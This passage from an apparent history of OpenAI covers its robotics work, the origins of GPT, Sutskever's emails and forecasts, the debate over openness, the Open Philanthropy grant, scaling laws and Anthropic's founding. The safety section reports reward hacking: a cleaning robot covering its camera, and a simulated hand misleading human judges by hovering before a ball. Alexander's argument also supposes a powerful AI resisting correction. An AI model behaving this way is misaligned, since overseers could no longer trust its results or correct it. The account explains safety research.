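In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) got round this by randomly varying the simulation. The object might be heavier in one round, the surface more slippery in another, and the camera slightly out of place in a third. A network that can cope with all these variations has a reasonable chance of coping with reality, which is in effect one more. The task was to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand until it matched a target position, then repeat this with new targets, up to 50 times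 without dropping the block.

Varying the simulation made training take much longer. The network needed about 100 years of simulated practice, which took 50 hours on the lab's computers, compared with 3 years of practice and 90 minutes of computing when the simulation stayed the same. But the variation was essential on the real hand, where the network trained without it managed a median of zero turns in a row and the one trained with full variation managed 13. The median in simulation was 50. Results on the real hand were also erratic, with one run reaching 50 turns and another ending after one.

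The team used the training system built for Dota 2 "without any modifications", which supports OpenAI's hope that its projects would yield general methods. Zaremba is the only founder among the 16 authors. Abbeel had left by then and appears only in the acknowledgements.

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the lab's robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube in simulation and that the physical robot would do the same in September. The lab published the result two years late, in October 2019, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to control the fingers. The team gave the best network ten attempts at a cube that needed 26 quarter turns, the most that any cube can need. It got through at least half of the sequence in six attempts and completed it in two of those. These attempts relied on a cube with sensors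 inside it. When the system had to track the faces by camera alone, it never completed the sequence.

OpenAI later closed its robotics team, Zaremba disclosed on a podcast in 2021. He said the lab could make faster progress in fields with plentiful data. The lab thereby gave up the household robot, the most concrete of the goals it had published in 2016.

### Kingma's generative models

Kingma had become known for the variational autoencoder, which he devised as a doctoral student. One network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and another is trained to rebuild the picture from the list. Training makes the copies more accurate while keeping the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The second network can then turn a list drawn at random from that distribution into a new picture.

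At OpenAI, Kingma worked on related models. Glow, which he and Prafulla Dhariwal published in 2018, uses an exactly reversible compression and can generate realistic faces. A common test of such models measures how few bits they need to encode a standard set of small photographs. Glow needed 3.35 bits for each colour value, a modest improvement on the 3.49 needed by the best earlier model of its type. Kingma left for Google that year.

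OpenAI used Kingma's tools for longer than it pursued his own projects. The Dota 2 team adjusted its network's weights with his Adam optimizer, and in 2021 the lab's first DALL-E image generator used a form of his autoencoder. Alec Radford used Adam and another of Kingma's training techniques in the text model that led to GPT.

### Alec Radford and GPT

Radford had no doctorate and was not a founder of OpenAI. He had left Olin College, a small engineering school near Boston, to start a company called Indico with friends. There he and Luke Metz developed an image generator. Nvidia's chief executive demonstrated it in April 2016 but mistakenly credited it to LeCun's laboratory. According to Radford's Indico co-founder Slater Victoroff, this slight was a large part of why Radford left Boston for OpenAI soon afterwards (Pressman, 2023, *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI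 chatbot*). An investor in Indico thought he left because his research needed far more money and computing power than a start-up could provide. Radford compared joining OpenAI to starting a graduate programme. OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2017 do not list him among its best-paid employees.

Language was then one of the lab's weaker subjects. In its 2016 goals, OpenAI said there were promising methods for translating or answering questions, but none for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document. Sutskever had already written to Musk that February that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now".

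Radford's first important result came from product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict each character from the ones before it. The training did not use labels showing which reviews were favourable. But whether a customer is pleased helps predict what they will write next, and the researchers found that a single unit among the network's 4,096 tracked this. When they fixed that unit at a positive value, the network generated enthusiastic reviews, and at a negative value it generated complaints.

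They then tested whether the network's internal numbers could help classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A simple classifier using them was right 91.8 percent of the time, beating the previous record of 90.2 percent, set by a combination of 30 models. The new system needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat every earlier result. It was much less impressive on other kinds of text. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it fell slightly short of an older method based on counting phrases, and it was poor at judging whether two descriptions of a scene meant the same thing.

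The experiment took about a month on four graphics cards that sold for around $1,200 each, so almost any university could have afforded it. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1* calls the model "GPT-0", which seems fair, because Radford kept the same basic method of training first on a large amount of unlabelled text and then using the result for other tasks.

Radford then needed a better network, and in June 2017 Google researchers published one, the transformer. His earlier network had to process text in order and carry all the information it kept forward in one set of numbers. For each word, a transformer calculates the relevance of every other word available to it and draws information directly from the most relevant ones. It can also process a whole passage at once during training, so it makes much better use of many processors. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's summary of Steven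 Levy's reporting for Wired, Sutskever realised the transformer's value immediately.

Radford and his collaborators trained a transformer to predict the next word in a collection of 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, according to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). This took a month on eight GPUs. They then trained the model briefly on each task they wanted it to perform. In June 2018 they reported that the model, GPT, had set new records on 9 of 12 language tests. Most of the earlier records belonged to systems designed for a single test.

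### Sutskever's emails on ideas and computers

In February 2016, Sutskever ranked top people above massive clusters of computers and told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that it was impossible to tell.

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a different assessment, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. He now thought that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single one, so Google's extra machines gave it only a limited advantage over a university. Several groups had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which could now be 100 times bigger and still finish in about the same time. Sutskever concluded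 that the smallest cluster a serious lab needed was now 10 to 100 times larger, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

Dota 2 probably changed his mind as much as anything other labs had published. He wrote in the same email that each experiment on the one-against-one game used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

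OpenAI was already spending heavily for its size. In 2017 it spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing, a little over a quarter of its total expenses. Much of that money went to Google, the company it had set out to rival. Berner and colleagues ran the Dota training on Google's cloud, and the lab was still using Google in December 2018, when Altman told Musk about a possible deal to move its computing to Microsoft.

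Sutskever set out the full argument in a memo to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, under the subject line "The business of building AGI". He argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed faster machines. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and respond to shorter ones by making the model bigger. Hardware speed therefore determined which breakthroughs were possible at any given time. He compared computers to particle accelerators, which are necessary for some discoveries even though they do not produce physical theories.

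He asked that OpenAI have the best AI results every year and expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying the GPUs would cost at most $12 million, and running them would cost another $5 million to $6 million over the next year. He also asked that OpenAI grow from 55 staff to 80 by January 2018, 120 by January 2019 and 200 by January 2020, and that it secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He believed AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

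The cluster alone would have cost up to $18 million, more than 60 percent of everything OpenAI spent in 2017. By Sutskever's estimate, it would still have been small compared with Google Brain's roughly 100,000 GPUs. The memo led directly to the founders' search for more capital.

Sutskever's views changed less than the two emails suggest. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, such as how to build a system that uses what it knows about one thing to learn another, and he said the lab was short of smart people to try out ideas. But in 2016 he had expected the missing ideas to come from exceptional people, and by 2017 he expected good people to find them almost inevitably once they had fast enough machines.

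### How the forecasts turned out

The memo contained several predictions with dates. The first four in the table were due within three years, by July 2020.

| Sutskever's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Robotics would be "completely solved" | It was not; the robot hand solved the hardest cubes in 2 of 10 attempts in 2019 |
| AI would solve a long-standing unproven theorem | It did, but years after the deadline |
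| AI would consistently win programming competitions | DeepMind's AlphaCode was about average in 2022; an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the university world finals in 2025 |
| There would be convincing chatbots, though none would pass the Turing test | Partly right; GPT-3 appeared in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four to five years | Progress was far slower |
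| From 2021, an overnight experiment might produce AGI, given an algorithm that would take another two to four years to find | It did not happen on that schedule |

The chatbot forecast was the best of them. GPT-3 could write convincing paragraphs by the deadline, but it often lost track of the conversation. Even in late 2022, demand for a chatbot was not obvious. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release.

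The hardware forecast was the furthest off. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip could do 125 trillion operations a second of the type neural networks use in 2017, and its 2020 successor could do 312 trillion. That is a 2.5-fold increase in three years, whereas Sutskever's rate implies a 1,000-fold increase. AI companies made up part of the difference by buying far more chips. Brockman said that Astra, in 2026, was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, which is twenty times the whole cluster Sutskever had asked for.

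The $10 billion estimate is harder to check because people do not agree on what would count as AGI. Brockman recalled in the same interview that the founders had imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Sutskever's short-term promises were no more reliable. In the memo he also wrote that the lab would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Researchers still have no complete defence against these altered inputs, which Goodfellow had studied. The forecast of staff numbers, which OpenAI could partly control, came closest. OpenAI had a target of 120 employees for January 2019 and had around 100 that March.

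He was mostly right about what AI would be able to do, but his dates were usually off by two to six years. Robotics is the main exception. Buying more computers, as the memo advised, would have worked out well, but anyone who relied on its dates would have run out of money.

### How far the founders set the agenda

GPT is the main evidence against the view that the founders set OpenAI's agenda. The product that made the lab famous came from a researcher whom the backers had not made a special effort to recruit, and it used the transformer, a type of network invented at Google. In January 2018 Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that Google could easily copy anything the lab published, but in the case of the transformer it was OpenAI that used Google's work.

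The founders' messages also show little sign that they expected language models to matter so much. In June and July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk long updates on Dota, robotics and self-play. The public parts do not mention the sentiment model, although he had helped write the paper that April. On 31 January 2018, less than five months before GPT came out, Brockman told Musk that the lab had a credible path forward in software, namely "self-play in a competitive multiagent environment". His list of ten major AI achievements from the previous five years included neither the transformer nor Radford's work.

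These messages went to a donor who wanted impressive demonstrations, and a program that beats professional gamers is easier to show off than one that predicts the next character of a review. But the lab's use of its computers supports the same conclusion. OpenAI measures training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. Training GPT took about 1 petaflop/s-day, while Berner and colleagues put the figure for OpenAI Five at about 770.

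The founders get more modest credit in Brockman's explanation of Radford's success. He said in 2023 that the lab liked Radford and had been "very supportive of him to do whatever he wanted", according to Pressman. Brockman was describing his own management favourably, but his account fits what is known. Radford had an unusual amount of freedom for someone with no doctorate, and Sutskever, who had spent years on networks that produce text, was his co-author on both the sentiment model and GPT. The donors paid for that freedom, even if the experiments themselves cost little. It may also have helped that Radford was under no pressure to publish often. OpenAI had promised in its launch post to strongly encourage publication, but by January 2018 Brockman was telling Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing".

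The founders had more influence over what happened after GPT. Google had invented the transformer and had far more computers, yet OpenAI was quicker to bet on making one model much larger. By Pressman's figures, GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages and GPT-3 from over 400 billion words. The lab's later scaling-law paper gave it a way to predict the gains from larger models. Sutskever had argued for that kind of bet since the summer of 2017. He and Brockman had the authority to make it, and Radford could not have funded it himself.

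OpenAI also returned to reinforcement learning. It used PPO to train its language models to give answers that people rated highly, a technique that grew out of its early safety research. Schulman helped to lead the work on ChatGPT. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by rewarding attempts that reached a correct solution. Brockman and Sutskever were already leading a team on reasoning in 2019. Bob McGrew, who worked on the robot hand and later became head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the lab had worked on reasoning for years before it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

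The founders were right that reinforcement learning would be important, but they had expected programs to learn mainly by competing with each other in simulated worlds. Reinforcement learning turned out to be most useful on a network that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. The November 2015 plan had put reinforcement learning before learning from human writing.

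## The first safety researchers and the Open Philanthropy grant

Altman's June 2015 outline made safety "a first-class requirement", but none of the nine technical founders worked mainly on it. The people who later led the lab's safety research came from outside the founding team. Before any of them arrived, OpenAI's promise to share its work with everyone had already drawn it into an argument about safety.

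### The argument about openness

On launch day Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He and Musk expected that if many people had AI, the well-meaning majority would hold back the occasional "Dr. Evil". Six days later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a long objection on Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He wrote that a villain who could control a superhuman AI would almost be good news, because he thought it more likely that nobody could.

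Alexander imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good tests his system until he is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best scientists join him and give him a long lead. If he publishes his findings as he goes, he loses that lead, and the most careless person with enough computers sets the pace for everyone.

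The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human intelligence to far above it in weeks or months. Alexander pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He also thought that human intelligence was limited partly by the size of head that fits through the birth canal, which does not limit computers. The second assumption is that AI is difficult to control. Programs follow their instructions as written, even when the programmer meant something else, and a powerful system might resist attempts to correct it.

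He conceded that OpenAI's approach made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he thought the harms openness might prevent, such as a monopoly or better AI for the rich, were too small to justify risking extinction. This is the least convincing part of the post. He expected governments to break up any company that became too powerful, and argued that a company could escape them only through a hard takeoff. But a few companies could become very powerful over ten years of steady progress, with governments among their customers.

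People who worried about AI safety did not all agree with Alexander. Krakovna (2016) thought in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrated power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced Alexander, was less categorical than he was. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) judged that more openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but that its later effects were complex and might depend on how much weight one gives to future generations.

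OpenAI's founders soon had to answer the argument. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket, and added that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's post and asked for Musk's counterarguments. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it released the email, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis. Hassabis had a stake in the question, since openness was one of his new rival's main attractions for recruits, but that does not make the argument wrong.

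Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's reasoning accurately and did not dispute it. He answered that the lab planned to be "less open" as it got closer to building AI, but would share everything for the time being to help with recruitment.

This answers only part of the objection. A lab that stops publishing in time can keep the last steps from Dr. Amoral, but it can't take back what it has already published. It also has to recognise that it is close, and a hard takeoff would give little warning.

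The founders soon disclosed the exception. In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In a draft reply included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote that this seemed best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He promised to give away "all the benefits" instead. Musk answered, "Sounds good".

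### The Charter and GPT-2

In April 2018 the lab made this position public policy in its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. The Charter also addressed the race that worried Alexander. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

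This was an unusual promise for a research lab, but it left a lot to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and settle the details case by case. The Charter also committed the lab to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, so OpenAI had to keep competing until it decided that a rival met its conditions.

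Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that the promise is missing from OpenAI's newer statement of principles. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI could do all of it while continuing to compete.

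The lab first withheld a major result in February 2019. The result was GPT-2, a larger version of Radford's GPT with 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the original. It could write a page of coherent prose from a short opening, but it needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires under water. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Radford, Sutskever and five colleagues warned that people could use it to generate fake news, spam and abuse. They released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data, quoting the Charter's line about publishing less.

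The EFF, an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought it had handled the decision badly by hinting at dangers without giving evidence. Withholding the model also had limited effect because the method was public. OpenAI admitted in the same post that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to gain some time.

It used the time for a staged release. The first version was 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and OpenAI followed it with a model about a quarter of the full size in May, a half-size model in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested the risks. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The quarter-size model scored 6.07, the half-size model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final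 increase as one reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model five times as large. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Altman wrote in 2026 that the original worry was "misplaced" but had led the company to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

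He is probably right about GPT-2, though this was harder to know in February 2019 than afterwards. The nine-month delay did fairly little harm to other researchers. The precedent mattered more, because OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to it instead. There were both safety and commercial reasons for that choice, so an outsider can't tell how much each counted.

### $30 million and a board seat

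OpenAI's best-known outside support for safety came from Open Philanthropy, a group that advises Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune. Moskovitz had been on Altman's 2015 list of five possible governors. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that do the most good per dollar.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the terms of the grant and the reasons for it. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years, which the lab could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. If the first payment arrived in 2017, it made up about 30 percent of the donations OpenAI received that year.

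Open Philanthropy said openly that the money was secondary. Its case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all a role in how OpenAI approached safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for early analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause.

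Open Philanthropy thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure, so it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely. It listed Alexander's post among its sources. OpenAI had since said publicly that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, so by 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

Open Philanthropy also explained why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a leading lab would probably have far more influence over the outcome than an organisation that only studied the risks. Even a small chance of this could make a seat on the board very valuable.

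It then disclosed its personal ties to the lab. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, by then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing this was right, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI one of the two leading labs of its kind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and two of those advisers worked there. It did not say whether it had consulted those two on this question. Karnofsky would also oversee his housemates' work. The same friendships probably made it easier for him to learn what was happening inside the lab, which was a large part of the partnership's purpose.

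### Did the grant speed up the race?

Some people in Open Philanthropy's own circle thought the grant was a mistake. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (not the donor Reid Hoffman) wrote that the grant was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement in return for the seat.

In a companion post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that the lab did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If the research did lead there, OpenAI had turned DeepMind's comfortable lead into an arms race, and each lab would be tempted to skip safety work for fear that the other would finish first. If not, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away from organisations working directly on the problem. He acknowledged that Christiano and others there were doing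 real safety research, but did not see how that work made sense in the same organisation as an effort to build more powerful AI.

Moskovitz answered similar criticism years later on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is clearly right, since the lab was already more than a year old when it received the money. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised capital and created its for-profit company sooner, and he hoped the grant had slowed things down.

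The accounts give this some support. At the end of 2018, OpenAI's assets exceeded its liabilities by only $2.2 million. If Open Philanthropy had paid $20 million by then, the lab would have been about $18 million in deficit without that money, and would have had to find another donor, cut spending or turn to investors. Moskovitz also suggested that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the "up to $1B" from its original funders, which is unconvincing because they did not cover the 2018 shortfall. It is also unclear whether an earlier search for investors would have slowed the lab down or given it more money for computers.

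Karnofsky defended the decision in early 2023 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he rejected the view that OpenAI was a negative force, and thought any company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also distinguished the grant from the lab's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

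The grant may have had real benefits, but there is little public evidence of what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but wasn't sure what he could share "for legal reasons". Field lists a September 2017 message in which Karnofsky was reportedly "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company, so he at least didn't approve of everything. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one at the end of the three years, but has not reported any results on its grant page.

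### Reward hacking, backflips and the work on alignment

Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah were all on Brockman's list for the first dinner in 2015. Amodei, who trained as a physicist before moving into machine learning, joined from Google Brain in the summer of 2016. Christiano joined from Berkeley by March 2017, and Olah from Google in 2018.

They had begun working together before they were colleagues at OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) tried to turn a worry about distant superintelligence into problems that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could study. Schulman was the only one of its six authors then at OpenAI. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm, and uses a cleaning robot as its running example.

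| Problem | How it could arise with a cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it covers its camera |
| Scalable supervision | Its owner can check only a small part of its work |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
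| Distributional shift | It learned in an office and behaves badly in a factory |

The first two problems come from giving the robot the wrong goal. In the third, the goal is right but takes too much work to check often, and the last two can arise even if the goal is perfect. Most of these difficulties were known already. The paper's main contribution was to describe them in terms that researchers in the field respected, at a time when many regarded talk of AI risk as science fiction.

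Christiano's best-known project at OpenAI dealt mostly with the third problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but very difficult for a task such as tidying a room. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the program learn the reward from people's choices instead. The paper was a collaboration on safety between researchers at OpenAI and its rival DeepMind.

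The program starts by acting more or less at random. Software picks two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and a person chooses the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment a score that fits these choices. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predictor assumes that the person will choose the first clip with probability:

e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

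Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the predictor to make the person's choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning adjusts the first network to earn more of the predicted reward. As the network's behaviour changes, the software shows the person new clips, and the cycle continues.

The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks, a program trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The method was less reliable on seven Atari games, where it usually fell short of training on the score, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. It did better than training on the score in Enduro, a driving game, probably because people gave the program credit for almost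 overtaking a car. In all of these experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the program did.

The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. On the table-tennis game Pong, the program then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. People therefore had to keep judging as the program changed, and they had to be able to recognise good behaviour. In another OpenAI experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be holding it. This is another form of reward hacking, in which the robot earns its reward by misleading the person judging it, and it remains one of the main objections to the technique.

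In 2019 Christiano, Amodei and six others applied the method to GPT-2, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. They had told the judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the bug rewarded it, and by the time they woke the model was writing fluent text that was all sexually explicit. The technique was meant to make AI safer, but once the bugs were fixed it also proved very useful commercially, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

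Olah worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. His team examined an image-recognition network unit by unit and traced the weights between them. They found, for example, that the network recognised cars by combining units that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels, with weights that favoured windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This was good evidence that people can sometimes understand what a network has learned, although the team had explained only a small part of one network.

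### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The same circle also led the work that made OpenAI's models much more powerful. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured how a language model's loss depends on the model's size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Loss is a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI led the research. Amodei, Radford and Tom Brown, who had also worked on the human-preferences paper, were co-authors.

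They found that the loss follows a power law. If data and computing power are plentiful and N is the number of weights, then:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Each doubling of the model's size therefore reduces the loss by only about 5 percent, but the gains kept coming, and some trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. The network's shape mattered very little. A lab could therefore train several small models, draw a line through the results, and estimate how good a very expensive model would be before paying for it.

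The formulas also indicated how to spend a larger budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size in proportion to computing power raised to the power of 0.73, and data in proportion to computing power raised to about 0.27. With ten times the computing power, a lab should make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learn more from each piece of text, so training a very large model and stopping early made better use of computing power, even though doubling the data reduces the loss slightly more than doubling the model size does.

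OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. Brown was the lead author of the paper and Amodei the senior one. The model had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, nearly five times as much computing as OpenAI Five. A user could show it a few examples of a task in the prompt, and it would often do the next one without further training. (DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it had learned from. The main prediction, that bigger models would be better, still held.)

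This work strengthens Hoffman's criticism, though it directs it at the researchers rather than the grant. The $30 million gave OpenAI some time, but Amodei and his colleagues gave it a method for predicting what larger models would do, and then built one that drew other companies' attention. They defended this work by arguing that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that a lab which cares about safety can influence the field only if it is among the leaders. GPT-2 partly supports this, since the human-preferences method would have been hard to test on language without a model that could write. But the argument has no obvious limit, since it justifies each larger model, including those that push competitors to build their own.

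### The founding of Anthropic

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei, by then its vice-president of research, was leaving. It thanked him and credited him with leading the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president.

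All seven of the new company's founders had worked on the research described above. Besides the two Amodeis, they were Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Olah and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work and helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Five of them co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Christiano left at about the same time but started his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike, Christiano's co-author from DeepMind, joined OpenAI in January 2021 and took over much of the alignment work.

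Amodei gave his main reason for leaving in a 2023 interview with Fortune. He said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scaling alone would not give them the right values. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because it opposed selling AI. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to commercialise AI, and that he had found it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision instead of pursuing his own.

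His explanation is believable, but he gave it after Anthropic had become a competitor that benefited from looking more careful. OpenAI's version was diplomatic and mentioned no disagreement about safety. A document from Musk's lawsuit suggests how strong the commercial pressure was. In October 2020, according to Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars. Anyone who wanted the lab to commercialise more slowly would have been arguing against that need for money, and Microsoft had already invested $1 billion.

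The forecast that the new project would focus less on products proved wrong within a few years. Anthropic released a chatbot, Claude, in 2023, and in April 2026 Desmarais reported that Anthropic was worth $800 billion, about as much as OpenAI. The researchers who had hoped to make OpenAI safer had founded another leading lab, and their old critics could reasonably count it as part of the arms race they had warned about.

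Several of OpenAI's donors helped fund Anthropic, this time in return for shares. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose trading firm had given money to OpenAI, led the next round in 2022.

Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. He endorsed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, to replace him, and she joined that September.

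## The 2017–18 dispute over money and control

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted more money than its donors were likely to give. Musk regularly gave $5 million a quarter, while the lab was spending about $7 million, and in a July memo Sutskever asked for far more hardware. In its March 2024 statement, OpenAI put the eventual need at billions of dollars a year, far more than any of the founders thought a nonprofit could raise. A company can raise sums that a charity can't because its investors can hope to get their money back many times over.

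Musk already had doubts about the nonprofit structure in December 2016, when he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because OpenAI's sense of urgency was lower than DeepMind's. Field lists the email among the trial exhibits. After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Brockman proposed that the lab stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and at some point turn into a government project. On 11 August, the night the Dota program beat a professional on stage, Musk wrote "This is the triggering event" and asked the others to meet about the next step.

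So Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted a company. They had not settled who would control it, or for how long.

### Seven open questions and a missing payment

In late August Brockman and Sutskever discussed their doubts with Shivon Zilis, the adviser who kept Musk informed. Just after midnight on 28 August, she sent Musk a summary that listed seven unanswered questions. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the summary.

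| Question | What Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis |
|---|---|
| Who has control at first? | They asked whether Musk needed absolute control, or whether everyone else together could overrule him in extreme cases |
| How long does it last? | No one person could have absolute control of AGI; power had to be shared after two or three years, whatever happened to them |
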